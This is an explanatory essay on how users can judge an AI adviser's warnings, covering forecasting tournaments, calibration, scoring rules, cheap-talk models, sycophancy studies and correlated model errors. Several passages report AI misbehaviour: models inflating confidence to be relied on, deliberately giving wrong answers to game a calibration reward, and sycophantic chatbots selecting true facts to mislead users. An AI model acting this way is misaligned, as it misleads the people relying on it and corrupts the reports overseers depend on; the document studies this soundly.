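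Some owners will change the plan and go ahead. An owner who hears that the plan will probably fail may negotiate a lower rent, open the bakery and succeed. The record then shows a false alarm, although the warning may have saved the business.

Someone who knows how often similar bakeries fail when their owners get no advice can indirectly check warnings that people heed. Suppose 20 in 100 such bakeries fail. An AI reviews 100 plans and warns against 26, and the owners of those 26 all give up. Of the other 74 bakeries, 2 fail. About 18 of the 26 abandoned bakeries would therefore have failed, so about 69 per cent of the warnings were correct. No single owner could do this calculation, but a bank or the AI's developer might have enough data. It works only if the owners who got advice had plans much like those of the owners who didn't.

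A bank could also ask the AI for forecasts about new businesses and keep the forecasts sealed until the results are known. Nobody would act on the warnings, so all of them would count toward the AI's track record. The bank would have to do this before anyone relied on the AI, and the business owners would get no benefit from warnings that turned out to be right.

### Forecasting tournaments

Public forecasting tournaments already work much like the sealed forecasts. Participants give probabilities for events such as elections, and organisers score every forecast once the outcome is known. The outcome rarely depends on whether anyone believed a particular forecast. AI advisers' best current track records come from these tournaments.

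The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of its professional forecasters, the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's score in each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
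| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant, so the best bots as a team were about as good as ten professionals. Four of those professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of the ten best scored −0.3 and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

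De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports similar results elsewhere. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

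Some AI forecasters also have a record of making money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a start-up says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. When the AI bets wrong, whoever owns the account loses money. But founders whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it, so stories like this are weaker evidence than a tournament that publishes every participant's score.

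The bakery's owner can't assume that the assistant on their phone is as good as these bots. Alexander explains that an AI forecaster is usually a well-known model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. It is slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot. The track record is for the whole system, and the same model may do much worse without the program.

Developers also replace or update models faster than most businesses succeed or fail. The bots improved so much between mid-2025 and spring 2026 that their old record would have greatly understated their reliability. An update can also make a model worse without changing its name, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. A developer could test each new version on old questions, but the new version may have learned the outcomes during training.

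A good record on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. In the climate tests, models were much better at textbook questions than at predicting how policies would interact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats as an open question whether AI forecasters' accuracy on well-specified questions would extend to vaguer ones about the distant future. The question "Will this bakery still be open in two years?" is well specified, but the AI would find much less published information about one small business than about an election.

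Tournament bots also have no customer to please, so their record is mostly evidence of ability. A user also needs to know whether the AI will report its estimate honestly to someone who hopes for a particular answer. In the mathematics test by Arghal and colleagues, the same model's confidence on the same kind of question became about half as informative once the model had an incentive to get the user to rely on it.

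## Can calibration take the place of cost?

A bakery owner can't check an AI's forecast before deciding, and may never learn how its earlier forecasts turned out. But the AI can say how sure it is, for example that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of failing. A tester can then collect a few hundred such forecasts, wait for the outcomes and check whether about 70 per cent of the plans given that figure failed. If the AI's figures prove reliable, users have some reason to believe the next one, even though the AI loses nothing by being wrong.

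### Calibration and discrimination

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the plans it gives a 70 per cent chance of failing do fail. But calibration alone does not make a warning useful. Suppose 20 in 100 plans fail, and an AI says "20 per cent risk" about every one of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't tell from its figures which plans are more likely to fail. The AI lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher figures to plans that fail than to plans that succeed.

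Researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately. To find the calibration error, they group claims by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of claims that were true, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more claims. They often measure discrimination with AUROC. In the bakery case, this is the chance that a randomly chosen failed plan had a higher risk figure than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

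The table shows three invented AIs that judge the same 100 plans. The discerning AI picks out 26 plans as risky. Of those, 18 fail, compared with 2 of the other 74. The alarmist AI picks out the same 26 but overstates every risk.

| AI | Stated risk | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% for every plan | 0 | 0.50 |
| Discerning | 69% for 26 plans, 3% for 74 | about 0 | 0.90 |
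| Alarmist | 95% for 26 plans, 40% for 74 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The alarmist AI is badly calibrated but much more useful than the constant one. An owner who knows the alarmist AI's record can read "95 per cent" as 69 and "40 per cent" as 3. Nobody can correct the constant AI's figures this way, because they are the same in every case.

### A penalty that favours honesty

Calibration would be easier to trust if the forecaster had a reason to state its true estimate. A proper scoring rule provides one, because it gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting exactly what it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score. If the forecaster reports a risk of *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the plan fails and *p*² when it succeeds. If the true risk is *r*, the expected penalty is

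*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)².

If the risk is 60 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. Even an honest forecaster faces the 0.24, because the outcome is uncertain. The extra 0.09 for reporting 0.9 is the cost of deviation. The formula for the expected penalty has the same form as the one for the begging chick's fitness in the model by Számadó and colleagues. Both have one part that honesty doesn't affect and another that is smallest when the signal is honest.

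Some penalties that look sensible don't encourage honest reports. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event had a 0.6 probability would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

The Brier score also rewards discrimination. In the bakery table, the discerning AI's average penalty is 0.07, the constant AI's is 0.16 and the alarmist's is 0.20. But a single score can mislead, because it ranks the alarmist below the constant AI, whose figures are useless.

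Honesty is the best strategy under the rule only if the forecaster wants nothing except a good score. Suppose the owner will drop the plan only if the stated risk is at least 0.8, and the forecaster wants to be heeded. Reporting a risk of 0.6 as 0.8 adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating if being heeded is worth more than 0.04. If it is worth 0.09, the forecaster will report every risk between 0.5 and 0.8 as 0.8. If the risks in that range are equally common, the average risk behind those exaggerated reports is 0.65.

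A larger penalty narrows the range in which the forecaster exaggerates, but only slowly. Multiplying the penalty by four halves the range, to risks between 0.65 and 0.8, and multiplying it by 100 still leaves risks between 0.77 and 0.8. This is because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is very small for small exaggerations.

### When the penalty makes talk credible

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, model a sender who wants to influence the receiver but is penalized for miscalibration. Their main example is a website that rates its products. Customers see the rating but not the algorithm behind it. The site's penalty is the average gap between the probabilities it claims and the true frequencies, multiplied by *λ* (lambda), which represents the damage to its reputation. When *λ* is zero, the game is ordinary cheap talk.

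The model also fits a developer that fears lawsuits and wants owners to drop their plans. Suppose its AI knows which 20 of 100 plans will fail, and owners drop a plan if they think the risk of failure is at least 50 per cent. The AI can say "50 per cent" about all 20 bad plans and 20 of the good ones, and "0 per cent" about the remaining 60. Both statements are perfectly calibrated, because half of the first 40 plans will fail and none of the other 60 will.

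The developer is tempted to add one more good plan to the first group. The group would then have 41 plans, of which 20, or 48.8 per cent, would fail. A gap of 1.2 percentage points across 41 plans comes to 0.5. If each dropped plan is worth 1 to the developer, it gains 1 and loses 0.5*λ* by adding the extra plan. A *λ* of 2 or more keeps the AI calibrated even if owners always obey. If *λ* is 1, the AI stays calibrated only if owners heed the warning no more than half the time. If *λ* is zero, owners ignore the warning completely.

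The penalty thus makes claims credible even though they are free to make, and in the equilibrium that suits the sender best, the sender never incurs it. Guo and Shmaya prove this for a broad class of penalties when the receiver has a yes-or-no decision and the sender always wants the same answer. Receivers respond less to a sender with little reputation to protect, and that sender may also need to make more extreme claims. Guo and Shmaya's example is Airbnb, which lets hosts call themselves "superhosts" only if they cancel fewer than 1 per cent of bookings. The standard is so high that two guests whose bookings were recently cancelled already have grounds for suspicion.

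A calibrated sender can still withhold information. In the bakery case, suppose a failed plan loses as much as a good one gains. Without the AI, 80 owners would gain and 20 would lose, a net gain of 60. With it, 60 owners open successful bakeries, so the net gain is the same. The AI's warnings are calibrated and discriminate well, with an AUROC of 0.88, yet the owners as a group are no better off than if they hadn't asked. If it had told them all it knew, they would have gained 80. The Brier score does penalise this vagueness, since the AI scores 0.10 and would have scored 0 with full honesty. But an auditor who doesn't know what the AI knew can't tell whether 0.10 was the best it could do.

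Real penalties may be too weak to produce even calibration. The property site Redfin labels a house a "hot home" if it gives it at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 such homes in Cook County, Illinois, in 2018, and only 53.1 per cent received an accepted offer in that time. A mistaken warning is even harder to penalise if the owner drops the plan after hearing it, because there is then no outcome to check it against.

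### Training models to state their confidence

A developer can apply a scoring rule during training, on questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model also state its confidence *q*, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward. The model then received 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

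The Brier penalty would not work alone. A model could avoid it entirely by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With the reward for correctness included, a model that has a chance *p* of being right and says so can expect

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

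| Training | Calibration error, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy (62.1 per cent, against 63.0 without it). On unfamiliar questions, the model told its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as on familiar questions, but its calibration error was seven times as large. A version trained on mathematics did worse on both measures, with its AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60 and its calibration error rising from 0.10 to 0.25. The models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

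A developer can't simply strengthen the penalty to outweigh a model's other incentives. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when a reward encourages deliberate mistakes. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that gives its best answer, with a 30 per cent chance of being right, and honestly reports that confidence can expect a score of 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Tan and colleagues observed models learning to do this on some questions in practical datasets. Raising the reward for correctness along with the penalty removes the incentive.

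Their results also show that developers can bias a model's stated confidence. The Brier rule penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that still favor honesty but penalize one of these errors less, and the trained models tended to err in that direction. A user who doesn't know which reward the developer chose can't tell whether to adjust the model's confidence up or down.

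More recent work has kept the basic method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, again uses correctness minus the Brier penalty. Unfamiliar fields remain the main difficulty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) warns that models may learn the verbal patterns of their training questions and fail on new tasks, and that further training can undo their calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on new kinds of question but still found them challenging. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal signs of confidence carried over between similar sets of questions but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

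*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate program to estimate a model's confidence. The program stayed well calibrated when it moved from mathematics to factual questions, which is encouraging, but neither field is much like forecasting whether a small business will survive.

### How well current models do

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 200 multiple-choice questions that have been kept private. Some require calculation or spatial reasoning. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five did worse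 than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the volunteer was right 70.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 82.7 per cent. The volunteer made up for the lower accuracy by knowing better which answers were doubtful. Someone who is right 70.5 per cent of the time and always states that figure as their confidence would score 0.208, and the volunteer's score was about half that. The corresponding figure for Gemini is 0.143, and its score was only 28 per cent lower.

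*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, each asked three times. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90 per cent confidence in all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and was right 83 per cent of the time. Because it claimed "at least 90 per cent" for right and wrong answers alike, that claim had a likelihood ratio of 1. Claude Fable 5 did better. It was right in 95 per cent of the 97 answers to which it gave at least 90 per cent, and in 65 per cent of the 20 to which it gave between 80 and 89. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

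Confidence is hardest to judge where nobody knows the answer yet. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. They then had it estimate its chance of settling each one and try to do so. They excluded eight conjectures that the model or researchers had settled before it gave its estimates, and five with faulty wording, which left 87. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine, with proofs in the proof checker Lean.

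| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got with a constant estimate of 50 per cent. But its estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who tried only the 17 conjectures with estimates of 75 per cent or more would have solved 24 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of the rest.

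The way the model chose the conjectures probably exaggerates its overconfidence. If it made random errors in judging thousands of problems, those it picked as promising would include many it had overestimated. The AUROC is also uncertain because it depends on nine successes, several of which used related arguments. Still, the result resembles that of the alarmist AI. The model's figures were useful for comparing problems but far too high to take literally, and before seeing the results, nobody could have known how far to lower them.

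### What reaches the user

A model's estimate of how likely it is to be right is useful to readers only if its answer conveys that estimate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three older models' confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. They measured the models' confidence from internal probabilities, which users don't normally see. People then read each model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions the readers greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

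Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People trusted an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". But in the cases Steyvers and colleagues selected because this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people gave better calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't test the matched wording on new participants.

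But people's own answers didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model, and when they overruled it they were right only 33 per cent of the time. An honest "I am not sure" helps a bakery owner more if they can ask an accountant.

A user who can check an answer needs a reason to do so. *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (2026) argues that stated uncertainty is part of a repeated game in which users learn when to rely on the AI. In its framework, the AI makes a recommendation and signals its uncertainty, and the user either accepts the recommendation or pays to verify it. The signal's effect depends on the feedback and payoffs that the interface attaches to it. In a pilot study with 180 people, a system designed on this principle led users to verify more often and to accept wrong answers unchecked much less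 often.

This gives the incentive to the user, who has something to lose, and doesn't require the AI to have a motive. But it could recreate the problem of the 0.8 threshold. If users learn to accept confident answers and check hesitant ones, a developer that benefits from acceptance has a reason to reward confidence during training. The language model in the Confidence Game inflated its confidence when its fees depended on being used.

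### Is a penalty in training a cost to the AI?

A scoring rule in training is in one sense a cost of deviation, because responses that misstate the model's confidence earn less reward and so become less common. Like the animals that would die if they exaggerated, a trained model could stay honest without being penalized, even long after scoring has stopped.

The running model still has nothing to lose. Sánchez notes that analysts and military officers who sign reports prepared with an AI's help answer for any mistakes, while the model doesn't. A person's fear of being wrong extends to new situations. The bakery employee may never have warned a director before, but can foresee the consequences of a false alarm. Training, however, penalises misstatements only on the questions that the developer scored, and its effect on other questions depends on how well the habit carries over. In the experiment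 by Damani and colleagues, it carried over only partly.

Other rewards can also work against the scoring rule. If users give higher ratings to reassuring figures, training can lower the risk an AI states for a bakery plan, just as the wish to be heeded raised the forecaster's figure. The scoring rule can't counteract this until the bakery has succeeded or failed.

Users can't see how these rewards are balanced, so they can't infer honesty from the penalty the way a director can infer it from an employee's fear. They have to rely on tests of the finished model. For a figure such as "a 70 per cent chance of failing", the relevant test would use forecasts about small businesses, made for owners who hoped to hear something else.

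## Can checkable reasons or a second adviser take the place of cost?

Few bakery owners will have test results like that for the assistant on their phone, but any owner can ask it why the plan will fail. Suppose it replies that the plan depends on selling 300 loaves a day, but the oven on the equipment list can bake only 180. The owner can check the oven's capacity. If the assistant is right, the plan has a real fault, whether or not the warning was sincere. The claim costs nothing to make, but it can be tested, like the sparrow's badge.

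The owner still has to judge how much the fault matters, since a bigger oven might solve the problem. A reason also covers only what the assistant chose to mention. The assistant may have left out something worse, or something that would have made the plan look better.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people who can prove their claims may end up revealing everything, even what they would rather hide. Suppose a broker is selling a bakery. As far as the buyer knows, its yearly profit is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, and the buyer will pay one year's expected profit. The broker can show the accounts or withhold them, but can't forge them.

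If buyers assumed that a bakery offered without accounts was average, they would offer $50,000 for it, and every broker with a better one would show the accounts. That would leave only bakeries making less than $50,000 without accounts, so a sensible buyer would offer $25,000 for those. Brokers whose bakeries made more than that would then show their accounts too. This would continue until only a broker with the worst bakery had nothing to gain by showing the accounts.

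This fails if proof is expensive. If an audit costs the broker $10,000, bakeries making less than $20,000 stay unaudited, because buyers will pay $10,000 for an unaudited bakery and an audit would leave the broker with less. It also fails if the buyer doesn't know whether the broker has anything to show. If half of all brokers have no accounts, those whose accounts show less than about $41,000 can claim to have none, and buyers will pay about $41,000 for any bakery when the broker shows no accounts.

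Someone using an AI faces both problems. Checking the oven takes a minute, but checking a claim about how many people walk past the shop could take a week. The owner also can't tell what the assistant noticed. If it praises the plan without mentioning the oven, it may have found the oven adequate, never compared the figures, or seen the problem and left it out. Unlike the broker, a language model can invent its evidence, so the owner can safely rely only on claims that somebody has checked.

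### How true statements can mislead

Checking every claim would stop an assistant from lying, but it could still choose which true things to say. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly from evidence supplied by a chatbot that tends to agree with them.

In one of their examples, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round the user voices an opinion, more often the one they currently find more likely. The chatbot then looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot passes on one of the two at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever better supports the opinion the user has just voiced. The user assumes the choice was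 random and updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would reply with a supporting fact 40 per cent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that may only report true facts can reply with a supporting one whenever at least one of its two facts supports the user's claim, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of the time. The user expects support 60 per cent of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40 per cent if they are safe, so the sycophantic replies resemble what the user would expect if vaccines were dangerous. Each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds by 1.5. Twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones would move the user from 50 per cent confidence to over 99.

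Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This happened in half the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered and could make facts up. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this rarer, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

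They then warned the user that chatbots may flatter, and the user estimated how much this one did as the conversation went on. These informed users were misled much less often. When the chatbot could invent facts, they were misled most often at moderate levels of sycophancy, because heavy flattery was easier to detect. When it was limited to true facts, they were misled more often as sycophancy increased. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that could invent facts, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

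A user who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its facts could correct for the selection. If the chatbot always looks for a supporting fact, it will find one 84 per cent of the time when the user is right and 64 per cent when the user is wrong. So the user should multiply the odds of being right by only 1.3 when the chatbot offers a supporting fact, and divide them by 2.25 when it finds none. But the informed user in the simulation has to work out both how much the chatbot flatters and the truth about vaccines from the same replies.

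The remaining danger is small for a perfect reasoner. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at even odds, and whose expectations about chatbots are right on average, will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 per cent of conversations. Chandra and colleagues worry about scale, since even a tiny fraction of a billion users is a lot of people. Real users also reason less well than the simulated user, but unlike it, they can consult other sources.

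### Examples chosen to fit

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result about examples. Suppose 30 of 100 owners have the right theory of why bakeries fail and 70 have a wrong one. Each tells an assistant their theory and gets examples generated to fit it. If the owners take these examples for a fair sample, each will become more confident, but about 30 will still have the right theory and about 70 a wrong one.

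They tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
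|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who guessed "going up by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 learned almost nothing from this true example of the rule. The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm every guess. The exact size of the fall in confidence is uncertain, because 16 per cent of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Most people in every group failed to find the rule. Nothing was at stake in the puzzle, and people may defend a business plan harder than a guess about numbers.

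Random examples helped because the participant's opinion played no part in choosing them. A bakery owner can get some of the same benefit by deciding in advance which bakeries to ask about, such as the last 20 to open in the county. The assistant then has much less room to pick and choose than if the owner asks for examples of similar bakeries.

### Two advisers with different aims

The owner could also consult a second adviser, who might mention what the first left out, but whether this helps depends on what the two advisers want. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two biased experts who speak in turn. The client learns no more from two experts who lean the same way than from the less biased one alone, but hearing both is always better when they lean in opposite directions. A second assistant would therefore add little if both flatter,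 but pairing a flatterer with an alarmist could help.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that even two heavily biased advisers can reveal everything when there is more than one thing to find out. Suppose one adviser wants the owner to overestimate costs but doesn't care what the owner believes about demand, while the other wants to mislead the owner only about demand. The owner can ask the first about demand and the second about costs, because neither has a reason to mislead on that subject. This works only if the owner knows what each adviser wants and both advisers know the facts.

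### An expert, a quack and a judge

Often the client's problem is that one adviser knows the answer and the other is bluffing. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) analyse a judge who hears from an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. Both advisers want only to be chosen.

Suppose a bakery's first-year result is equally likely to be anything from a loss of $100,000 to a profit of $100,000. One assistant, the expert, has the data and knows the result exactly, while the other has no data and makes up a forecast. The owner has a rough estimate that is never off by more than $50,000, and can reject any forecast further from it than that. If the expert tells the truth and only one forecast passes this test, that forecast is the expert's. If both pass, the owner can't identify the expert from this test alone.

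If the owner then tossed a coin, the quack would do best by forecasting something near break-even, because such a forecast survives 50 per cent of the time, while a forecast of a $100,000 profit survives only 25 per cent. Since the quack would favour forecasts near break-even, the owner could no longer treat two surviving forecasts as equally credible.

In the equilibrium that is best for the owner, the owner more often breaks ties in favour of the more extreme forecast. A quack who forecasts a $100,000 profit and survives is chosen 83 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for one who forecasts break-even and survives. The extreme forecast survives less often, so the quack's overall chance of being chosen is about 21 per cent either way. Since every forecast gives the quack the same chance, it is willing to spread its forecasts as widely as the true results. An expert would also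 gain nothing by switching to another figure, and lying would raise the risk of contradicting the owner's estimate, so the expert tells the truth.

A forecast is extreme here if it is unlikely to match what the owner already believes, whatever its tone. The owner loses nothing by favouring the extreme forecast, because the owner does so only when the two assistants are equally likely to be the expert. In this example, the owner identifies the expert with certainty 58 per cent of the time and chooses correctly 79 per cent of the time.

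Ottaviani and Sørensen found that a single expert who wants to look competent shifts their advice towards what the client already thinks. Hörner and Onuchic remove this bias by letting the client choose between two speakers and break ties against the expected answer. They mainly apply this to training chatbots on people's choices between two answers. If raters favoured the less expected answer whenever they couldn't decide, chatbots would no longer be rewarded for pandering.

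Raters probably do not do this, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often favoured agreement. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which both speakers babble. Reputation can also bring the pandering back. If the owner starts out 80 per cent sure that the better-known assistant is the expert, that assistant will keep its forecasts within $25,000 of break-even when it knows nothing.

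The proof also requires one speaker to know everything the other knows and more. If each has independent, imperfect information, the proof no longer shows that they will tell the truth. Two commercial assistants reading the same business plan probably don't fit this pattern of expert and quack very well.

### How far to follow an extreme report

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers a user with one adviser, which reports its estimate honestly with a known probability and otherwise might say anything. To get the best guarantee against the worst the adviser could say, the user should take moderate reports at face value and treat any report beyond a certain limit as if it were at that limit.

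Suppose an honest adviser's estimate of a plan's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and the user's loss is the square of the error in their final estimate. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is honest, the limits are about 33 and 67 per cent. The user should accept a reported risk of 60 per cent but treat a report of 95 per cent as 67 per cent. If the chance of honesty is 95 per cent, the upper limit rises to about 83 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or lower, the limits meet in the middle and the user should ignore the adviser.

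That threshold of one half applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether the bakery will fail. When there are more possible answers, such as which of ten problems will cause the failure, advice can sometimes be useful even if the adviser is probably dishonest, because a dishonest adviser finds it harder to cancel out the information an honest one would give.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they model different decisions. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a judge decides whom to believe, and a false extreme claim is risky for a quack because the judge's own knowledge will often expose it. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, a user decides how far to act on a single report, and an extreme report from a hostile adviser can do the most damage. An owner might reasonably prefer the assistant with the more surprising forecast and still act on a milder version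 of it, although neither model covers that combination.

Assuming the worst is also too pessimistic for most assistants. An assistant that flatters its owner isn't trying to ruin them, and an owner who knows about the flattery can take its most serious warning more seriously than these limits allow.

### Do AI advisers make the same mistakes?

A second opinion is most useful when the second adviser makes different mistakes from the first. A warning from the discerning AI raises the estimated risk from 20 to 69 per cent. A second warning, from a copy of that AI, would raise it to 95 per cent if the two made their mistakes independently, but would leave it at 69 if they always made the same mistakes.

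Current models seem to be somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A standard formula converts a correlation *ρ* between *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

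*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

It gives 1.4 for these three. If the errors of the two bakery advisers had the same correlation, the second warning would raise the estimated risk from 69 per cent to only 78. But if the second adviser approved the plan, the estimate would fall back to 20 per cent, as it would with independent advisers. In this example, shared errors make agreement weaker evidence without weakening disagreement, so the owner learns most from a second adviser when it contradicts the first.

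Switching to another company's model may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, which was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

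Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Similar training data and similar human ratings are obvious candidates, although further training on human preferences made the errors of three small models slightly less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared hundreds of models, also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

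Unanimity among AI models can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The nine were worth about two independent votes, and the panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of three sets of questions.

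The "right answer" in these tasks is a human judgement, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) has the same limitation, since it measures models against a panel of human experts. Three models labelling conversations between tutors and pupils agreed with one another much more than with the experts, and their majority verdict was no closer to the experts' than the best single model's.

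Forecasts avoid that difficulty, because we can later check who was right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise, but the correlation probably overstates how many mistakes they share. If two good forecasters each give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both miss by 70 percentage points, though neither may have made a mistake. Such luck raises the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

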